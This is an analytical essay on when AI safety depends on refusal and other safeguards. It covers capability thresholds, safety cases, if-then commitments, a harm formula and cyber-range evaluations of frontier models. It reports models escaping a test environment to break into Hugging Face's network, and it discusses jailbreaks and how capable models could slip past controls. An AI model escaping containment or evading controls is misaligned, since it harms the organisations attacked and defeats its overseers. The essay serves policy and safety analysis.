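# When AI safety comes to depend on refusal: capability thresholds and safeguards for deployed models

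## What can stop a deployed AI model from doing what a harmful request asks?

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are general-purpose systems. The skills that let them find and repair a flaw in payment software are much the same skills a thief would want for breaking in through it. A developer deploys a model by making it available through an app or an interface that other programs can call. A few users will then ask for help with serious harm, such as attacking a computer network or making a biological weapon. Researchers call this misuse and distinguish it from misalignment, in which a model does harm that no user asked for.

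Suppose a user asks three AI models, all with internet access and the ability to run code, to "break into this bank and move the money". The weakest model tries but fails, writing a script that crashes or reporting a nonexistent flaw in the bank's software. A far more skilful model could carry out the intrusion but refuses. The third, just as skilful as the second, starts to comply, but a separate program that reads the exchange recognises the attack and stops it.

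The attack on the bank fails whether the model lacks the skill, refuses, or is blocked by a separate program. If the user tries again, only the lack of skill is sure to stop the attack, however clever the user is. Someone using the weak model can reword the request a hundred times, claim to work for the bank's own security team, or break the job into harmless-looking steps, and none of that supplies the missing skill. The same tricks may well persuade the model that refused. A user who works out what the separate program detects can try to disguise the attack.

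### Capability and willingness

A deployed model may fail to carry out a harmful request because it lacks the capability, or because it has the capability but refuses to use it for that purpose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) made this distinction early. Its 21 co-authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and institutes, asked developers to test separately whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm and whether it has the propensity to cause it. In misuse, the bad intention comes from the user, so the propensity test is partly a test of whether the model resists a malicious user's attempts to get at its dangerous capabilities.

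Testers mismeasure a model's abilities if they treat a refusal as inability. Anthropic (2023) warned in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that training a model to be harmless can make it refuse a test task it is able to do. A tester who asks for a working cyberattack and gets a refusal still doesn't know whether the model can hack.

A safeguard, or guardrail, is any measure that keeps a model's abilities from being used to cause harm. The most familiar is refusal, in which a model declines a request it could fulfil. Developers train models to do this. A classifier is a separate program that flags or blocks harmful exchanges. It is usually a smaller AI model or one that reads the main model's internal activity. Developers also monitor use over time and limit who gets access.

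A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, certain patterns of dialogue could get models to cooperate with nearly any task as of September 2024, and nobody knew how to make refusal reliable without training models to refuse almost everything. Karnofsky added that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can train away even reliable refusals. Such a person can also run the model without the developer's classifier. Safeguards against misuse therefore work only while the weights are kept from people who would misuse the model.

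A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aerospace and car makers also use them.

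### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments in a safety case for an AI model into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. In its example, a diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because the robber is in jail (control), because the robber does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches that it is safe (deference).

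To make an inability argument, a developer first has a red team, people whose job is to attack the system, list the ways someone could do serious harm with the unrestricted model. The red team then devises proxy tasks, which are safe, easier tasks that the model could do if it were capable of the harmful ones. For an attack on a company's servers, one proxy is to spot weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information. The developer trains the model on human demonstrations of these tasks, to draw out any hidden ability, and shows that it still fails. Finally, the developer must argue that outsiders will not do much better during the product's life by giving the model new tools or prompting it more skilfully. Nobody can foresee every such improvement, so Clymer and colleagues want a margin of safety, with the model failing even at tasks much easier than the dangerous one.

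To make a control argument, the developer repeats this exercise with the restrictions switched on. The developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model too, will pursue their best available plan for causing harm, and tries to show that the restrictions would stop that plan. A trustworthiness argument is about what the model would do if it had a clear opportunity to cause harm. The developer tests the model in a wide range of situations, then argues that its good behaviour will continue in untested ones. A deference argument relies on the judgement of an AI adviser whose reliability the developer has already established.

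Clymer and colleagues classify monitoring and the filtering of inputs and outputs as control, and robustness to jailbreaks as trustworthiness. A classifier that blocks a harmful request is therefore a form of control. A model that declines the request itself is showing trustworthiness, or at least has not yet met an argument that would persuade it to comply. They also count attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model as control, even though this sounds like a way of restoring inability, because the developer imposes the restriction and has to keep checking it.

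The evidence a developer needs therefore depends on the safeguard. For a classifier, the developer needs evidence about whether determined attackers can get past it. Refusal raises the further concern that conditions in use differ from conditions in testing, which Clymer and colleagues call distribution shift. A model may resist the few people who spend some weeks trying to jailbreak it before release but give way to the far larger number who try afterwards. It may also fail on rare inputs that no tester sampled. Control can face the same problem, because a classifier is usually an AI model itself. Clymer and colleagues note that a control argument that relies on a watchdog model needs a trustworthiness argument for the watchdog.

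They expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and eventually on deference, as models grew more powerful. Inability comes first because it is the simplest and strongest case while it lasts. If the unrestricted model is harmless, nobody has to prove anything about classifiers. But inability cannot last, since a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Control can work for more capable models, but only while the red team can think of attacks as good as the ones the controls are meant to stop. A model with superhuman abilities might find a way around them that no red team had considered. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes the same point about models that might manipulate the people around them. It predicts that arguments from inability and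 control will both fail eventually, because both need the model's abilities to stay below some level.

That last step applies most directly to a model that is itself trying to escape. A thief trying to get a request for help with a bank robbery past a classifier is a human adversary, with whatever help other tools can give. Control may therefore well keep working against misuse for longer than the general ordering implies, but the step away from inability is not delayed in the same way.

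A developer can run safeguards without its safety case depending on them. In 2023, Anthropic was already training Claude 2 to refuse harmful requests and using a classifier on prompts and replies. But Anthropic thought Claude 2 posed no significant risk of catastrophe because any dangerous information the model could offer either added little to what a search engine provides or was too unreliable to be of much use. A successful jailbreak could therefore do little harm. When a model is capable of serious harm, its safety case has to depend on refusal training like this.

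Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, object that this whole literature considers safety too late. Its arguments mostly justify releasing a finished model, whereas an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one step. The objection has merit, because a developer's choice of training data, for instance, affects what the model can later do for a malicious user, and a safety case that begins with red-teaming the finished model leaves that choice out. The objection does not change the distinction between a model that is unable to fulfil a harmful request and one that refuses to.

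### The origin of if-then commitments

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. Developers should deploy such a model only with very strong controls against misuse. Cyber-offence is first on their list of nine dangerous capabilities. By design, the rule doesn't depend on how well-behaved the model seems, and it already makes the required protections conditional on the model's abilities.

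ARC Evals, a testing organisation now called METR, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy with the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the aim as keeping protective measures ahead of any dangerous capabilities a developer's models have. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. The policy set up AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models had reached.

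Anthropic's policy distinguished a model's capability from its willingness to help. The ASL-3 level depended on a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", even if safety features stopped it from cooperating. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole the weights could almost certainly remove those features with further training, at less than one per cent of the original training cost, and so have the model's full ability. Safety features counted at a later stage. Before the model could be released, world-class experts had to attack it with its refusal training and misuse detection in place, and fail to get seriously dangerous help.

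OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which followed in December 2023, reached a similar result by scoring each model twice. OpenAI would rate the risk in areas such as cybersecurity as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. A model with high-risk abilities could thus reach the public if safeguards lowered its risk to medium or below, and the public's safety would then depend on those safeguards.

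Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment set out the general form: once a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections working, or delay until they are ready. Part of the appeal was political, because people could support this rule without first agreeing on when dangerous models would arrive. Those who thought such models were imminent could expect strong protections soon, and those who thought them remote could expect to pay for little beyond some testing.

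If-then commitments spread quickly after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks stating which risks they would find intolerable. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they also undertook "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not clearly state the capability thresholds that would trigger them.

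According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers following these frameworks now commonly evaluate a model's capabilities before applying safeguards, then assess the remaining risk or write a safety case. California has since put part of this process into law. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

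## Why do guardrails matter more as models grow more capable?

The argument that safety comes to depend on guardrails once a model is capable of serious harm has four premises:

1. Some users will ask for help with serious harm.
2. Below some level of ability, a model that complied fully would add little to what those users can already do.
3. Above that level, a compliant model would often give them success.
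4. Defences elsewhere in society, such as patched software and fraud checks at banks, will not close the gap in time.

If all four are true, then refusal and blocking are the main things that hold harm down once a model has passed that level.

Few people dispute the first premise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. An Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces (Basu, *Anthropic report*, 2026). The hackers in *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026) worked on a scale that few human teams could match. Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, and in that case someone was using Claude's answers to train another model. These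 are the cases Anthropic caught and thought notable, so they show that people make such requests but not how many do.

### The harm a model adds

A short formula shows how the other premises fit together. Let N be the number of harmful attempts in a year and b the share of them that get past the safeguards. Let c be the chance that an attempt succeeds with a compliant model, c₀ the chance that it succeeds without the model, and L the loss from each success. A user whom the safeguards block can still fall back on other tools, and then succeeds with chance c₀. The total expected loss in a year is therefore:

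N × [b × c + (1 − b) × c₀] × L = N × c₀ × L + N × b × (c − c₀) × L

The first term on the right is harm that would happen anyway. The second is the harm that the model adds:

**expected yearly harm = N × b × (c − c₀) × L**

If the model is no better than the tools people already have, c equals c₀ and the added harm is zero, even if every jailbreak works. Once c rises above c₀, the added harm depends on b, and the same leak in the safeguards adds more harm as c increases.

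Now suppose that society will tolerate added harm of H a year. With no safeguards at all, b is 1, and the harm exceeds H once:

c − c₀ > H / (N × L)

This is the crossover. Beyond it, the safeguards must keep b at or below H / (N × L × (c − c₀)).

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 attempts a year to break into companies, each success costs $10 million, no attempt would succeed without the model, and $1 million of harm a year is tolerable. If every attempt succeeded, the harm (N × L) would be $100 billion a year, so the crossover is at c = 0.00001, or one success in 100,000 attempts. If a tester ran the attack 1,000 times with a model at that level, there would be a 99 per cent chance that every run failed. At c = 0.2, a model without safeguards would add $20 billion of harm a year. To keep the harm to $1 million, the safeguards could let through at most 1 attempt in 20,000,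 or one every two years.

The tolerable share falls in proportion as the model improves, so a model that adds twice as much to the chance of success needs safeguards that leak half as often. The limit loosens if attackers could often have succeeded anyway. The following figures keep c at 0.2 and change only c₀:

| Chance of success without the model (c₀) | Harm the model adds with no safeguards | Largest share that may get past | Harm that happens without the model |
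|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 billion | 1 in 20,000 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion |
| 0.19 | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $19 billion |
| 0.199 | $100 million | 1 in 100 | $19.9 billion |

In the last row, the model needs only mediocre safeguards, although attackers are already doing nearly $20 billion of damage a year. People can be unsafe even when the difference between c and c₀ is small, because that difference measures only the model's effect.

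Someone has to choose the limit H. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold and note that other industries have them. The British nuclear industry, for example, considers a plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. At the time, AI companies didn't appear to have set any such limit. Koessler and colleagues would like companies to decide how much harm is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would lead a model to exceed that level. They would still base day-to-day decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

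*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI raises the expected losses from nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, then compares the result with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. It estimates that the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. But these estimates are unreliable, and most came from a language model playing the part of security experts. Nine human experts also judged one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, and they expected a much larger increase than the model did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise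 against basing decisions on them. They argue that the exercise is still useful because a developer who measures only a model's abilities cannot know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

The formula is also a simplification. N is unlikely to stay fixed, because easier attacks attract more attackers. Bypasses are not independent, since a person who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it and share it, so b might stay near zero for months and then jump. An average is also a poor guide when a single success would be a catastrophe. Still, the main result holds even if the inputs are far off. If the example overstates the number of attempts tenfold, the safeguards at c = 0.2 can let through no more than 1 attempt in 2,000, which is still a demanding standard.

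### Uplift over existing tools

Critics of early warnings about AI misuse argued that researchers were measuring what models could do without comparing it with what people could already do without them. A language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can a web search. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this objection into a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what closed models, web search and other existing technology already make possible. Analysts first identify the threat and the people behind it, then describe the risk and defences that exist without the model. They then assess what the model adds and how easily new defences could deal with the addition, stating all their assumptions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven published misuse studies against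 this standard and found six incomplete.

Kapoor and colleagues were writing about open-weight models, but their reasoning applies to any model. They applied the method to the automated search for software flaws and judged the marginal risk low, because attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and defenders could run the same tools. The researchers also knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this search with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent.

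The low rating for software flaws depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically as models improved. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could read a program, guess where it might fail, test the guess and return a working exploit with little human guidance. This had taken a skilled researcher weeks, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). It is still as right to subtract c₀ as it was in 2024, but for the best models the remainder is now much larger.

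How much risk a model appears to add also depends on the baseline. A developer who counts its rivals' models among the existing tools can truthfully report that its own adds little risk. The next developer can report the same of a slightly stronger model, and after ten releases the small additions have become a large one that no company had to justify. Comparing each release with the tools available at a fixed earlier date would avoid this, but it would also attribute to the latest model harm that others already make possible. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

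### Can a model recognise a harmful request?

The formula assumes that a developer can reduce b. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil. They argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as a legitimate email might. Anything malicious is on the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to have it refuse to write any emails. Biology has the same problem, since most of the questions a would-be attacker needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general.

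Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and blacklists of malicious web addresses, which work equally well on emails written by people. They make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also admit that defences outside the model place a great burden on everyone else. People have to change how they judge what they see, for instance, because a realistic video no longer proves that something happened.

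They seem right about text that looks innocent on its own, but their argument is weaker for a model that carries out an attack itself. To break into a bank, a model has to map the network, find a flaw and move from one system to the next, which gives it far more context than a request for a single email would. But that context still doesn't show whether the bank has hired the user to test its security. A model that refuses all such work turns away defenders, while accepting any claim of permission would help anyone willing to lie. Kapoor and colleagues raised the same difficulty about searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders can make identical requests.

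Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a guardrail. Narayanan and Kapoor think that reviewing an account's history is much easier than judging each request separately, because hundreds of requests reveal more than one does. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter people. But account review is itself a safeguard, and the public's safety still depends on it working. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. That seems the better position for hacking, since a model can reasonably refuse to attack a stranger's bank while something outside the model checks who the user is.

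### Will other defences arrive in time?

Failures in safeguards would matter much less if society could absorb the resulting attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how a new AI ability leads to harm. Somebody develops the ability, it spreads, somebody misuses it, and a first harm follows, which then causes wider damage. Refusal and limits on access act early in this sequence, and Bernardi and colleagues want more effort at the later stages.

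A criminal might use AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to spot such emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can also leave false documents on its servers, so that whatever a thief sells is worth less. In the formula, making the attack harder to start lowers N, better defence lowers c, and limiting the damage lowers L. Defences that work against every attacker also lower c₀, which reduces the harm that would happen without the model.

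Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to safeguards. Jailbreaks bypass safeguards, thieves may steal the weights, and some developers release models without safeguards. The falling cost of training will also put capable models in more hands. They cite an estimate that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020; two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. But adaptation rarely happens by itself. Pedestrian deaths, for example, fell partly because governments introduced speed limits and ran safety campaigns.

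*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) sets out an argument very like the four premises and finds its first steps "basically right". But Toner rejects the conclusion, which some people draw, that governments must indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, so enforcement would have to become more intrusive every year while achieving less. Toner focuses instead on the time between an ability's first appearance in the best models and its general availability, and would treat it as an "adaptation buffer". In that time, power grid operators could rework their security, software companies could build the new abilities into defensive products, and governments could plan for recovery from a large attack. Guardrails on the best models would provide part of that time.

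Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, and by 2026 several observers thought it was short. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), puts American developers' technical lead at a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan give a similar figure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A hospital that replaces its equipment over several years can't do much in that time.

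Schneier, a security expert, goes further than Toner and calls all attempts at control futile, from selective access to blocking certain requests. In Schneier's most telling example, two OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack, because both companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity, so it turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Safeguards against attackers can therefore also weaken the defence, and a developer who lowers b may raise c for the victims. This is a strong argument for giving defenders better access, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same access, since not every attacker has the skill to get equal results from a freely available model.

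The best evidence on whether defenders gain comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large American firms for defensive work but did not release it to the public. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms without access. The firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, and took no longer than before to fix flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent.

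Defenders with a head start can evidently find and fix many flaws, but two details limit what we can conclude from this about the fourth premise. First, the share of flaws exploited fell because attackers left the additional flaws alone. The number exploited did not change, so Mosk's figures show no reduction in attacks. Second, defenders had the head start because Anthropic was limiting access to the model, which is itself a safeguard. Nobody has run the same comparison with attackers who also have Mythos. Mosk also observes when a vendor issues a fix, but not when its customers install it.

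Once flaws are found, defence depends on whether organisations can check and ship fixes as fast as the reports come in, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). A mathematical model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) illustrates the danger of speeding up only one part of this process. In one version, attackers' activity stays within bounds only if it grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them. In a numerical example where AI speeds up both attack and defence, patching keeps up but discovery does not, so the expected number of exploits grows without limit.

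Contests between AI agents have had similarly mixed results. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that across 23 contests, defending agents patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws, while attacking agents got in through 28.3 per cent. But when the defenders also had to keep the service running and stop every intrusion, as a real company must, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Defenders outside a contest also need tools they can trust, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that frontier AI remains unreliable and hard to build safely into working systems.

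Kapoor and Narayanan remain the most confident that society can cope. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay they point out that for years fuzzers have been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. Anyone could download them, yet they became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a barrier around AI models brittle because a single breakthrough in cheap training could break it, whereas many separate defences would not all fail at once. Yet they also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and accept that restricting access might help in the short run. They think these defences are weak because American government is bad at the ordinary work of funding and coordinating them. That is a reason to improve government, but until that happens it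 also supports the fourth premise. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also wants to manage misuse mainly by addressing its downstream effects, but judges that AI currently favours the attacker in cybersecurity and may do so for some time.

The fourth premise is therefore already doubtful for a large software company with early access to the best models, but it holds for a school or a hospital running old software.

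### Fraud and other everyday harms

The formula also applies when L is small, though the argument is usually about catastrophes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that criminals attempt 10 million scams a year and each success costs the victim $1,000. N × L is then $10 billion. If $1 million a year is tolerable, the crossover comes when a model adds one success in every 10,000 attempts. A model needs no hacking skill for that, since fluent messages tailored to each victim might be enough. Murray and colleagues found that the AI of 2025 had its largest effect on phishing.

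Guardrails therefore matter for fraud well before a model can help with anything catastrophic. Evidence that a model could not help anyone build a weapon or bring down a power grid does not show that it could not help with scams. Refusal works worst against fraud because a scam email looks so much like a real one, so much of the protection has to come from banks, email providers and the review of suspicious accounts.

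Sexual images of real people are easier to address with refusals. Such images existed before modern AI, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had produced more than 100,000 of them by 2020. Newer models made it easy for people without technical skill to target a particular person. An image generator has no way to check whether the person pictured has consented, but it can refuse to make any nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this tradeoff worthwhile, and many developers make it. Users lose much less than they would if a model refused to write emails.

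### Ability that rises unevenly

A single measure of ability can miss a large rise in the risk from a model, because real attacks have several steps and failure at any one of them can end the attack. Murray and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances for the separate steps, each given that the previous one worked. A model with a 90 per cent chance at four of five steps and a 1 per cent chance at the fifth, writing a working exploit, would complete the whole attack less than 1 per cent of the time. If a new version also reached 90 per cent at the fifth step, it would succeed 59 per cent of the time. The average score over the five steps would rise from 72 to 90 per cent, which looks like steady progress, but the chance of completing the attack would rise ninetyfold.

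The simulated experts often cited narrow bottlenecks of this kind when explaining their estimates. For attacks on large infrastructure, they thought that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

The weak step also depends on the user's skill. A skilled criminal who can write the exploit may need the model only for the tedious remaining work, so the crossover comes earlier for that user than for a beginner, who needs a model that can do everything. The estimates show no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more.

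The chance of success, c, also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. Schneier stresses its importance and reports that the Czech company Aisle reproduced Mythos's findings with a smaller, cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness. The chance of success can therefore rise after release without any change to the model. The crossover differs for each kind of harm, user and set of tools, so a developer who waits for tests to show that a model has passed one may find that some users reached it months earlier.

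## Could a user get an AI model to hack a bank?

In February 2016, thieves tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank. They had broken into the bank's network about a year earlier, using emails that carried malicious software. They moved from computer to computer until they reached the ones that send orders over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. They then sent 35 payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the country's dollars. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them, and a spelling mistake in a recipient's name led another bank to stop a $20 million payment. The other four payments, worth $81 million, reached accounts in Manila that accomplices had opened months before, and most of the money disappeared through casinos. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer.

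A theft like this has four stages: finding a way in, moving through the network, reaching the payment systems, and getting the money out. The thieves reached the payment computers without anyone noticing, yet kept less than a tenth of what they tried to take. A model that is very good at breaking into networks may therefore be little help to someone who has no way to collect the money. There is strong public evidence of what AI can do in the first two stages, but little for the last two.

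### Finding a way in

A thief can enter a bank's network by tricking an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw in the bank's software. AI already helps thieves write deceptive emails, but it has recently improved most at exploiting flaws.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model to write working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts, Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers, a large step towards a full exploit.

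Those numbers allow only a rough comparison. A personal blog, harshitrathod.pages.dev (2026), puts the number of Mythos trials at 250, which would make its success rate 72 per cent, and describes the earlier attempts by Opus 4.6 as uncontrolled. It adds that nearly every successful run used the same two flaws, so Mythos did not find 181 different ways into Firefox. Mozilla had fixed all the flaws in the next version. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Still, these caveats do not account for a rise from succeeding almost never to succeeding most of the time. In a separate case, Mythos Preview chained four flaws together and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

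Carlini and colleagues also ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause from 1 to 5. At grade 5, the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got as far as grade 3 once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten programs that had all the latest fixes.

The most important finding for the bank example may be that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training could use this ability. They asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning. A typical fraudster would know less than these engineers about what to ask for and what to do with the result. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning rather than training aimed at it, so a developer can't easily leave it out of a model that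 is good at programming.

Many of the flaws would not help a thief. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an attacker crash a machine but not enter it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the software that separates customers' virtual computers in the cloud, but could not build a working exploit from it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more recent tests, in which models attacked current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 30 per cent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the challenges rated "Elite".

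A thief can use a flaw that already has a published fix instead of a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. When a software company publishes a fix, it also reveals what was wrong, and everyone who has not installed the fix is exposed. Turning a published fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do it with no human help, given the flaw's public reference number and the change to the code. A bank that installs fixes once a month is therefore much less protected than it was a few years ago.

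### Moving through the network

Once inside, an intruder has to find out what is on the network, collect passwords and take over one machine after another. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do this on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must work through without help. Its first corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

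Two OpenAI models solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, the first time it was used. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the AI Security Institute built it with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models solved it in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs.

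| Range | Route through it | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Planted by the testers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Planted by the testers | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 of 32 steps on average) |
| Zero Energy | None planted | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | None planted | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | None planted | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

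The Zero Energy result is more telling than the earlier one because nobody had planted a route through the range. The weaknesses in The Last Ones were put there for models to find, whereas experts had reviewed Zero Energy's design to remove weaknesses. Both Astra models still succeeded by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which the Institute had not seen a model do on its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost about $168 in computing, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

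Yet neither range had anyone defending it. On The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team watching and responding, as large banks do, so the test could not show whether a model can avoid detection or keep its access once someone starts looking for it. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer people to deceive. A configuration mistake let them start with more access to internal systems than the testers intended, though without passwords. The result therefore shows much more about how well the models can move through a network than about how well they can break into one.

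The Institute had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the result measures the model's ability, not what the public can do with the product. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest level of cyber capability.

A test by the consultancy Booz Allen came closer to an attack on a defended target. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how each model had its own machine and tried to go from first access to full control of a defended company network. Booz Allen scored the models on what the network's logs and intrusion sensors recorded. Only Claude Mythos gained full control. Booz Allen later revised its rankings, and it agrees with Schneier in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the harness matters too. The firm sells cyber services and uses the results to urge more American spending on both attack and defence, but scoring from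 logs at least guards against exaggerated success in the models' own reports.

### Reaching the payment systems

None of these ranges simulates a bank. The nearest comparison is the Institute's Cooling Tower, where an attacker must go through an ordinary office network to reach the final target, industrial equipment. Mythos Preview didn't finish it, but it got stuck in the office network, so the result is weak evidence of how well models can attack specialised systems.

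Payment systems have protections that an ordinary office network lacks. After the Bangladesh theft, SWIFT began requiring its members to separate the computers that send payment orders from the rest of their networks. Banks also commonly require a second employee to approve a large payment, so an intruder who controls one person's account still needs another. A model that can find its own route through Zero Energy might well find a way past these protections, but nobody has published a test of this. A full takeover of a simulated research company does not prove that the same model could send a payment.

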